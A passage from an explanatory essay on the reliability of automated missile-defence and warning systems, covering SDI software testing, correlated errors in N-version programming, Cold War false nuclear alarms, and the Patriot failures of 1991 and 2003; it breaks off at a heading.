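Testing would have to start again after each significant change to the program. Adams cites estimates that a programmer who corrects one error has a 5 to 50 percent chance of introducing another, so the old version's test results could not be assumed to hold for the new one. The Eastport panel expected the shield to evolve for decades as Soviet weapons did, so the program would have needed frequent changes.

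A computer could easily simulate 300 attacks, or 300,000, but making them realistic is hard. A simulated attack contains only the decoys its designers thought of, so a long run of successes shows only that the program can handle those. The panel recommended "red teams" to invent unpleasant surprises, which would help, but they couldn't think of everything either. The panel thought simulation could largely, but not completely, replace ordinary testing.

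Testing parts of the system separately would make it easier to run enough tests. Engineers who tested each of 100 platforms three times would have 300 results. If the platforms fail independently, those results are good evidence of how many would work in a real attack. But if all the platforms run the same program and face the same simulated decoys, the 300 results are close to one test repeated 300 times.

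### Independent failures and shared faults

If each of a shield's 100 platforms has a 10 percent chance of failing in an attack, the failures could be independent, as they might be if worn parts caused them. Alternatively, all the platforms could contain the same programming error, with a 10 percent chance that the attack triggers it.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given platform fails | 10% | 10% |
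| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that more than 20 fail | about 0.08% | 10% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> | 10% |

The averages are identical, so they cannot tell the engineers which kind of shield they have. Spare platforms would help only against independent failures.

Tests of individual platforms might not reveal an error they all share. If only a new kind of Soviet decoy could trigger the error, every platform would pass every test that left the decoy out. The comparison with nuclear missiles is weak on this point, because loose coordination would keep one platform's error from spreading to another, but the same decoy could still fool them all.

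The panel saw the danger and recommended diversity. Different companies would build different platforms with their own hardware and software, so that an error in one design was unlikely to recur in the others. Suppose that five companies each supplied 20 of the 100 platforms, and that each company's program had an independent 10 percent chance of failing. The chance of losing the whole shield would drop from one in ten to one in 100,000, but the chance of losing more than 20 platforms would still be about 8 percent. Both results assume that the five companies would make different mistakes.

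### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

Since the 1970s, engineers had hoped that N-version programming would make software more reliable. In this method, several teams write their own programs from the same specification, and the system follows the majority when the results differ. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 cases, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together in only about three cases in a million. The Eastport panel asked for larger experiments on the method, and specifically for a study of whether programmers' errors were correlated.

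By then, Knight and Leveson had already run the experiment reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two American universities the same specification and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The task happened to come from missile defence: the program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each student received 15 sample cases for debugging. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same errors from every program.

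The students wrote 27 programs. Between May and September 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and even the worst was right in more than 99 percent of the tests.

But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. In some cases eight of the 27 failed on the same input. Even at the highest failure rates these figures allow, independent errors would have produced such a coincidence in less than one in ten billion repetitions of the entire million-case experiment. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that, for this particular problem, they could reject the assumption of independence at the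 99 percent confidence level.

Their explanation was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts they had found hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

The experiment is limited evidence about the shield. Most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also counted a failure whenever any of 241 results was wrong, and 240 of those results were intermediate steps, so many failures may not have changed the decision to launch. On the other hand, they had carefully removed ambiguities from the specification. If the specification for a real project contained an error, every team could copy it.

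They also did not show that extra versions are useless. Suppose that each of three programs fails once in 1,000 cases and that a tenth of those failures are common to all three. The majority will then be wrong about once in 10,000 cases. That is a tenth of the failure rate of one program alone, but more than 30 times the rate designers would expect if they assumed the programs failed independently.

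Some systems can also switch to a safe state when their programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A missile shield has no equivalent safe state, because firing and holding fire can both be disastrous.

Cost used to discourage N-version programming, because writing five versions of a program costs roughly five times as much as writing one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. The lower cost does not make the versions' errors any more independent.

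### The 1988 assessment

Congress asked its technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, to study the programme, including whether anyone could meet its software requirements. The office's advisory panel included members from both sides of the debate, among them Parnas and Seitz. Its report, *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), called dependable software for an advanced missile defence "a formidable challenge" because realistic testing would be difficult. That difficulty was Parnas's central point, although the report's wording stopped short of calling the task impossible.

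The office wrote of a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure, which could be well below one half and still be far too high for a country that meant to stake its survival on the shield. The Los Angeles Times was blunter in April 1988. Its *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that, according to the study, the shield would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country needed it, and that nobody was likely to produce the software in the foreseeable future. In June, the newspaper's *News from June 8, 1988* said only that the software "might fail the first and only time it would be used".

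The Heritage Foundation, which supported the programme, also cited the study in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which argued, much as the Eastport panel had, that a decentralised system would need less complex software. The foundation compared a centralised communication network to old-fashioned Christmas lights, which all go out when one bulb fails. However, the final report of the programme's own *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative* found gaps between the testing the shield would require and the technology its planners could expect to have.

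The United States never built the shield Reagan had described. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American planners turned to defences against a handful of missiles, from a small hostile state or an accidental launch. Bowyer thought most people would find such a defence more feasible, because engineers could give it far more capacity than it was likely to need. Extra capacity offers some protection against random failures, but not against a decoy that every copy of the program misidentifies.

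When the programme ended, the argument about its software was roughly where it had been in 1985, because nobody had written the full battle management program. Bowyer quotes a review of American missile defence from about 2001, which counted 20 attempts in 15 years to destroy a target by direct collision. Six had succeeded, and none of the 20 had used a real battle management system to combine data from different sensors and direct the interceptor. Even a finished system might not have settled the argument. If it had deterred every attack, its software would never have faced the conditions that worried Parnas, and a single attack would have supplied only one of the 300 trials.

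## What happened when warning computers reported attacks that were not real?

The Strategic Defense Initiative's battle management software never faced a real attack or a false alarm, but Cold War warning systems reported several attacks that were not real. Both superpowers used radars, satellites and computers to look for missile launches and show the results to officers. These systems did not fire weapons, but an automatic defence would have acted on the same kind of signal.

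A missile defense that acted on a false warning would have fired its interceptors at nothing, but nuclear missiles set to launch automatically on the same warning would have started a war.

The computer scientist Borning (1987) pointed out that short warning times made computers unavoidable in missile warning too. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, ran the American system from inside a mountain in Colorado. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the system had 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions. That made it about as large as the early estimates for the shield's software.

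### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, an early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the report came with a certainty of 99.9 percent. The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway.

Wright points out that the radar correctly detected something big coming over the horizon where Soviet missiles would have appeared. It probably got the distance wrong. A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return, while an echo from a missile 5,000 kilometres away comes back in a thirtieth of a second. If the radar has sent more pulses in the meantime, its computer can mistake the late echo for that of a recent pulse and place the object far too close. The designers had not considered the moon, so the 99.9 percent figure reflected only the explanations they had thought of.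 Engineers fixed the problem within weeks.

The Canadian air marshal in command at NORAD had the warning checked, which *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* says took 15 to 20 minutes. Accounts differ on what the computer had calculated by then. According to a volunteer-written military encyclopedia on Fandom, it never predicted where any missile would land. If so, an automatic defence that needed a predicted impact point would not have fired, even without recognising the moon.

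### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the display as showing an unmistakable all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

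The false attack looked real because the data came from software written to simulate such a strike. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which introduces declassified records of the alarms, calls this a distortion. NORAD had been running the simulation to test its computers, and nobody could explain or reproduce how the data passed into the regular warning display. Four months later, the general in charge was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

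Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memorandum to President Carter, filed at the White House with Odom's cover note, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command noticed contradictions within a minute, because they also received data directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found nothing either. Senior officers conferred and judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

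By then the alarm had already caused ten fighters to take off, along with the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is also hard to reconcile with Brown's account.

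### A chip that wrote twos, 1980

Shortly before 2:30 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed what followed for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The command's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines, because he had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon after, submarine-launched missiles appeared on a display at the Pentagon.

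The fault was in a device that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent the posts messages to check that the lines were open. These messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's staff had no display of the outgoing numbers, so they couldn't see what the other posts were seeing.

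Within minutes, according to Air Force personnel, every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
- Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

Even so, it took about half an hour to close the incident. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a conference of senior officers partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the procedure for such a conference, the airborne command post for the Pacific prepared to take off, and it did so after NORAD's commander confirmed that nothing was coming.

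On 6 June, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. Bomber crews started their engines again, three days after the system was found to be producing false warnings. GAO lists another conference of senior officers that day, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum from that afternoon, records that officers kept the alarm from reaching that level. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again.

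### A handful of missiles, 1983

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a few land-based missiles. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* attributes the alarm to an inadequate satellite system that mistook reflected sunlight for the flames of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false. His best-known reason was that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

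The evidence for Petrov's alarm is thinner than for the American alarms, which led to official reviews within months. His reasoning is known mainly from what he said years later. PBS estimates that this alarm and the three others it discusses each lasted less than ten minutes.

### How often officers had to decide

The famous American alarms were a small share of the warnings that officers evaluated. From January 1979 to the end of June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors. Officers held another 147 about possible threats to North America, or one every three or four days. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up natural sources of heat. Computers and communications equipment also produced false data, perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of this before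 June 1980.

Four times in those 18 months, officers called a threat assessment conference, which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One followed the November simulation and another followed the faulty chip. A third was called in October 1979, after a radar on the West Coast tracked an old rocket body falling out of orbit. That morning, Odom (1979) reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three radars had indicated "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. The fourth was called in March 1980, after the Soviet Union launched four missiles for training from a submarine area near the Kuril Islands and one seemed at first to be on a path that could reach the United States.

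Nobody ever called the final stage, a missile attack conference with the president. An automatic defence would have had to make the same distinction between false alarms and real attacks every few days for years without a mistake.

### Did people or sensors stop the alarms?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980, because people recognised the machine's error and did nothing irrevocable. Brown had drawn much the same lesson from the 1979 false alarm. This is the usual argument for keeping people in charge, and it has considerable support. The officers asked whether the warning made sense, which the equipment was not designed to do.

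But the officers' judgment depended heavily on having a second source. In 1979 and 1980 they could compare NORAD's display with data directly from the sensors. PBS says that in three of the four cases it describes, officers decided not to respond when the satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. If they had seen only NORAD's display, it is much less clear that they would have been right.

Petrov's reasoning would not have helped in 1979, because the simulated attack was as large as a real one. An officer who checked only whether the numbers were plausible might have believed it. That check exposes a fault only if the fault produces an implausible attack, as the random twos did.

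People also caused part of the trouble. NORAD's staff had recognised the danger of testing software on the live computers and asked for a separate machine, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the 1979 alarm, the Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million. Engineers had also chosen to test the communication lines with messages in the format of an attack warning. GAO considered the 1979 and 1980 failures preventable and attributed them to faulty procedures and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages.

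### Sagan's argument

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made the best-known case against the reassuring interpretation in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. According to the National Security Archive, he treated the alarms as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct an error.

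Sagan argued that the outcomes depended on circumstances nobody controlled. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, the sensors might have appeared to confirm the false display. During a political crisis, officers might have been more willing to believe it and launch bombers. He also thought the organisations learned the wrong lessons, because officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape and paid less attention to the design that had let these faults spread.

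In March 1980, NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the previous November's false alarm. The safeguards dealt with test data, but less than three months later a different component sent out false attack reports by a different route.

Sagan was arguing partly against theorists who believe that organisations can handle dangerous technology reliably if they have backups, thorough training and a strong concern for safety. The official reviews are good evidence for their view. The direct line from the sensors to the command posts was a deliberate backup, and it worked in both years. After June 1980, NORAD also took the missile counts out of the line checks, gave its staff a display of outgoing messages and added automatic checks for corrupted data. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should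 compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

The fact that no war followed doesn't settle the matter for either side. If the four threat assessment conferences count as independent trials, the absence of disaster in all four is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a chance of disaster as high as 53 percent each time. The true chance was surely far lower, since each disaster would have required several further mistakes, but that conclusion comes from knowing the safeguards rather than from the four outcomes. Sagan's hypothetical crises are equally hard to test.

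The view of GAO, Congress's auditing agency, was closer to Sagan's than to the senators'. In 1985 it testified that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the earlier alarms. It also reported that year that the false events "have not stopped" despite the repairs.

### What if a computer had required two sensors?

The most useful safeguard in 1979 and 1980 was a comparison, which a computer can also make. The American system was designed to detect an attack in two physically different ways, using satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track the missiles. If an automatic defence could fire only when both kinds of sensor reported an attack, the result would depend on whether its computer read the sensors directly or relied on data that another computer had processed.

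| False alarm | What the sensors detected | Rule applied to direct sensor data | Rule applied to processed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | The moon, by radar | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| 1979 | No attack | Holds fire | Could fire, if the simulation included both kinds of sensor |
| 1980 | No attack | Holds fire | Unpredictable, because the false numbers were random |
| 1983 | Sunlight, by satellite | Holds fire | Holds fire |

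With direct data, the simple rule gives the right answer all four times, and faster than the officers did. This is a serious point in favour of automation, though in 1960 the rule is right because the United States had no warning satellites yet. A defence that waited for a satellite warning that year would also have held its fire in a real attack.

The rule works because separate sensors seldom make unrelated mistakes at the same moment. Suppose that satellites report a false attack 100 times a year and radars twice a year, and that each report lasts ten minutes. Two reports overlap if they begin within ten minutes of each other, so the expected number of overlaps is

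100 × 2 × 20 / 525,600 ≈ 0.0076 a year,

or about one in 130 years. The figures are invented, and they leave out shared faults such as the 1979 simulation, which entered the system after the point where the two streams of data came together.

Having two sensors also does not prevent a defence from misreading a real object. The Soviet training missiles of March 1980 had hot engines and solid bodies, so satellites and radars could both have reported them correctly. Their destination was still uncertain, and a defence that judged it wrongly would have fired on a Soviet exercise.

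Requiring both kinds of sensor to agree also means that more real attacks will be missed. If each kind detects 95 percent of real attacks, independently of the other, both will detect the same attack only about 90 percent of the time. An enemy could make this worse by destroying one set of sensors. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors early in an attack.

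The greatest difficulty for the Strategic Defense Initiative would have been the delay in confirming an attack by radar. The satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles, and the northern radars about 15, so radar confirmation came at least ten minutes after the first alarm. A missile's boost phase, when its engines are burning, lasted five minutes or less. To confirm a satellite warning within that phase, the planners would have needed a second, different kind of sensor in space.

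## Why did the Patriot missile system fail in 1991 and 2003?

The Cold War warning computers could only report an attack, but Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence, can also fire. In 1991 it failed to engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because a rounding error in its timekeeping had been growing for four days. In 2003 it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, because its computers had reported missiles that were not there and the crews had learned to trust the computers.

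### How Patriot finds and engages a target

A Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and a control station where the crew sits. A battalion usually has six batteries, coordinated by its headquarters. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the radar tracks an object by sending out pulses and locating it from the echoes. The computer uses a series of these positions to work out the object's height, speed and direction, then compares them with the values expected for an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile.

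To track a fast object, the computer predicts where it will be at the next radar pulse. It then processes only the echoes from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer accepts it as a real target. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer ignores the object's echo.

The crew can run Patriot in semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley says automatic mode gives the crew few points at which to influence the computer's decisions.

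When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. The system's main targets were then Soviet aircraft, which flew slowly enough for people to approve each shot. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to also engage short-range ballistic missiles, which left too little time for such approval. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley thinks the Army emerged from the war with far too much confidence in it.

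### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. No Patriot battery fired at the Scud. Alpha Battery, which guarded the nearby air base, had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on. To use that count in a prediction, the computer converted it to seconds by multiplying by 0.1. But binary notation has no exact form for a tenth, just as decimal notation has none for a third. In binary a tenth is

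0.0001100110011001100110011…,

and the pattern never ends. Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, held numbers in 24 bits. It kept 23 digits after the point and cut off the rest. Arnold (2000), in *The Patriot Missile Failure*, calculates that this made the stored value too small by about 0.000000095.

The computed time therefore fell behind by 0.000000095 seconds with every tick, ten times a second. In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the total error was

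3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate away from a Scud:

| Hours since the last restart | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The figure of 687 metres implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere in the same report, GAO puts a Scud's speed at 3,750 miles an hour (1,676 metres a second). Arnold uses this lower speed, which gives a shift of about 575 metres.

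Either distance was far too large. Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. Data from Israel showed a shift of 20 percent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it reaches 50 percent after about 20 hours and 250 percent after 100 hours. Alpha Battery had passed the 50 percent limit more than three days before the attack.

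Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) that the rounding error does not explain the miss by itself. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not the time since the crew switched the system on. If the recorded times of both pulses are slow by the same third of a second, the error disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels two millimetres.

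According to Skeel, when programmers adapted Patriot for fast missiles, they wrote a more accurate routine for converting the time but did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a slow time from an accurate one, which left the whole 0.34-second error. Skeel does not name his source and GAO does not mention the routine, but his account fills a gap in GAO's. If he is right, the old, less accurate conversion would have done no harm if the programmers had used it throughout.

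### What the Army knew, and when

The Army learned of the fault two weeks before the attack. On 11 February the office in Huntsville, Alabama, that managed Patriot's software received data from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared that one might shut the system down.

The programmers corrected the fault quickly and released new software on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and told them a correction was on its way. It did not specify how many hours counted as very long. Officials told GAO they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack. The Army blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging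 transport in wartime.

A crew that knew the limit could have avoided the problem by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The Army could have calculated the limit from the Israeli data with one line of arithmetic (if eight hours give 20 percent, 20 hours give 50), but had not done so.

The machine made the error, but people had the means to prevent its consequences. Reliability is defined over a stated period of operation, and the length of that period was decisive here. Patriot's designers had expected it to move often to avoid detection and to run for only a few hours at each site, which was too short for the error to do harm. The Army instead put batteries in fixed positions and left them running for days, without checking whether the software still worked under those conditions.

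Any battery with the same software would have developed the same timing error after running for the same time, so a second battery switched on at the same moment would have given no protection.

Even with a correct clock, Patriot might not have stopped the Scud that hit the barracks. Analysts still dispute how often it hit the Scuds it fired at in 1991. But the episode supports Parnas's claim that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation required shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two.

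### The missile defence of 2003

Patriot's main task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was again to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, judged its performance in that task "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The Board counted eight definite successes and one probable one, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that crews held fire against six more missiles because of where the system predicted they would land.

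The Board acknowledged that these missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. Still, the radar, computer and interceptors did what the Army needed, and the failures were in distinguishing friendly aircraft from missiles.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003 (early the next morning in Kuwait), a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado, killing both men on board. The aircraft was returning from a mission over Iraq and was beginning its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

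Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's own signal. The computer identified such missiles partly by how they flew and partly by the absence of an IFF reply. Its programmed description of them was very broad because it covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado matched it. The board thought the description should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

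An IFF reply would have prevented the mistake, and the battery had two ways to get one:

- Mode 4 uses an encrypted code. The battery's equipment for it was working, but the Tornado did not answer. The board thought the likeliest reason was a power failure in the aircraft's IFF, of a kind that might not trigger a warning in the cockpit.
- Mode 1 uses an unencrypted code, and all coalition aircraft in Iraq had it. The battery had not loaded the codes, perhaps because of its poor communications.

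One safeguard in the aircraft and one on the ground therefore failed together. Headquarters had a wider picture of the sky and might have provided a third. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. One figure may be the time available and the other the time the crew took, though neither source says so. The British figure is probably more reliable because it comes from the inquiry into this accident.

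The board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. The rules of engagement allowed a battery to fire in self-defence. If the threat had been real and the crew had waited, they might have been killed.

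Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a persistent critic of Patriot, doubted parts of this account. In The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), he argued that the only type of anti-radiation missile in the region flew at about twice the speed of sound, while the Tornado was flying slower than sound, and asked how the software could have confused the two. Part of the answer is that the programmed description was broad and not limited to weapons in the region, but the published summary does not give the speeds it allowed. Postol also inferred that the battery had recorded no data, so nobody could be sure it had queried the Tornado properly. It is unclear from the summary whether such recordings existed, but the British board did have witness statements and the aircraft's own data recorder.

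McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, studied the Tornado accident using a method developed by Nancy Leveson. Leveson argues that a system of reliable parts can still be unsafe, because accidents also come from the way working parts interact. The Tornado accident is an example, since the board believed that only the aircraft's IFF had broken down. The classification program applied its rules correctly, but the rules were unsuitable for the airspace it was monitoring.

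### The F/A-18

Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Published accounts of the shootdown contradict each other.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported on a summary of US Central Command's investigation, released that year. According to the summary, one battery mistook the Navy jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

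In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby to prevent it from firing. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

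These accounts disagree on whether the computer misidentified a real aircraft or tracked a target that did not exist, and on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's own 2007 report supported the first version, that Patriot had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. False tracks were a known problem. Robert Riggs, a reporter travelling with a Patriot unit, told CBS that the screens showed nonexistent missiles, and that he saw a manufacturer's technician run into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

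The safeguard was weak in either account. In Central Command's account, people treated agreement between two batteries as confirmation. Two Patriot radars running similar software can make the same mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between a radar and a heat-sensing satellite. In Hawley's account, the second check depended on an officer remembering, under pressure, that an order to get ready would also be an order to fire.

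In the same campaign, a person also attacked a friendly target by mistake, without a computer making the decision. An American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had targeted him, assumed it was Iraqi and fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery.

### Why rare threats make false alarms likely

The two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the engagements by American Patriot units. That share depends on both the system's accuracy and the small number of real missiles.

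The following example is an illustration, not an estimate of Patriot's real error rate. Suppose that the computer mistakes one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile and never overlooks a real missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so it would raise about 41 false alarms, alongside alarms for the nine real missiles. The probability that any given alarm was real would be

9 / (9 + 41) = 0.18.

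A computer that was right about 99.9 percent of friendly flights would still be wrong in four alarms out of five. A crew that fired at every alarm would shoot down 41 friendly aircraft to stop nine missiles. (The match with the 18 percent above is a coincidence.)

The same computer would look very different in a bigger missile war:

| Real missiles | False alarms from 41,000 friendly sorties | Share of alarms that are real |
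|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41 | 18% |
| 90 | 41 | 69% |
| 900 | 41 | 96% |

Trusting the computer is sensible when 900 missiles are on the way, because a crew that stopped to question each alarm could let many of them through, but it is dangerous when there are only nine. The Defense Science Board similarly thought that a largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

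Patriot's actual record was much better than the example, with one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,500 sorties. But because there were only nine real missiles to engage, it would have had to shoot down no more than one friendly aircraft per 450,000 sorties or so to keep friendly fire to one engagement in 100. These calculations treat each sortie as a single chance of error, although some flights passed several batteries and others passed none.

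No plausible improvement in the classification software would have been enough by itself, so Patriot also needed a working IFF, which offers separate evidence about each aircraft. The Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft could not reliably share and match their tracks, which left a battery "very much alone".

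### Undisciplined automation and thin training

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory why his crews had trusted the system so readily. He described their work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. The inquiries had already established what individual operators did, but Vane wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable.

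Hawley and his colleagues first blamed what they called undisciplined automation. Engineers had automated one task after another without working out what this would require of the crew. Operators got whatever tasks the computer couldn't handle, and nobody had established whether people could do them or how to train them. Over some 25 years, Patriot's operators had gradually gone from controlling the weapon to supervising it, but the Army's training and procedures still suited the old job.

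The crews also did not know how often the computer was wrong. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the operators' training did not cover it. The developers assumed that crews would make up for the software's mistakes, but no test had confirmed this. The crews believed that the computer would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

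Rote drills reinforced Patriot crews' trust in the automated system, and the Army often gave key positions to inexperienced soldiers. After the 1991 war, the Army had cut training and lowered the experience level of its crews. Its board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly for crews with so little training. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control. Psychologists have also studied automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, in the laboratory.

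Hawley had a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. He recalls an investigator telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. No version of it was published until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check how specific the original prediction was. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same diagnosis, and both inquiries criticised the training.

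His diagnosis also implies that the 18 percent is the error rate of the computer and crew together, after the Army had spent years teaching crews not to question the computer. It doesn't measure how well Patriot would have done with skilled operators, or how a well-trained crew would have done without the automation.

### What the Army changed

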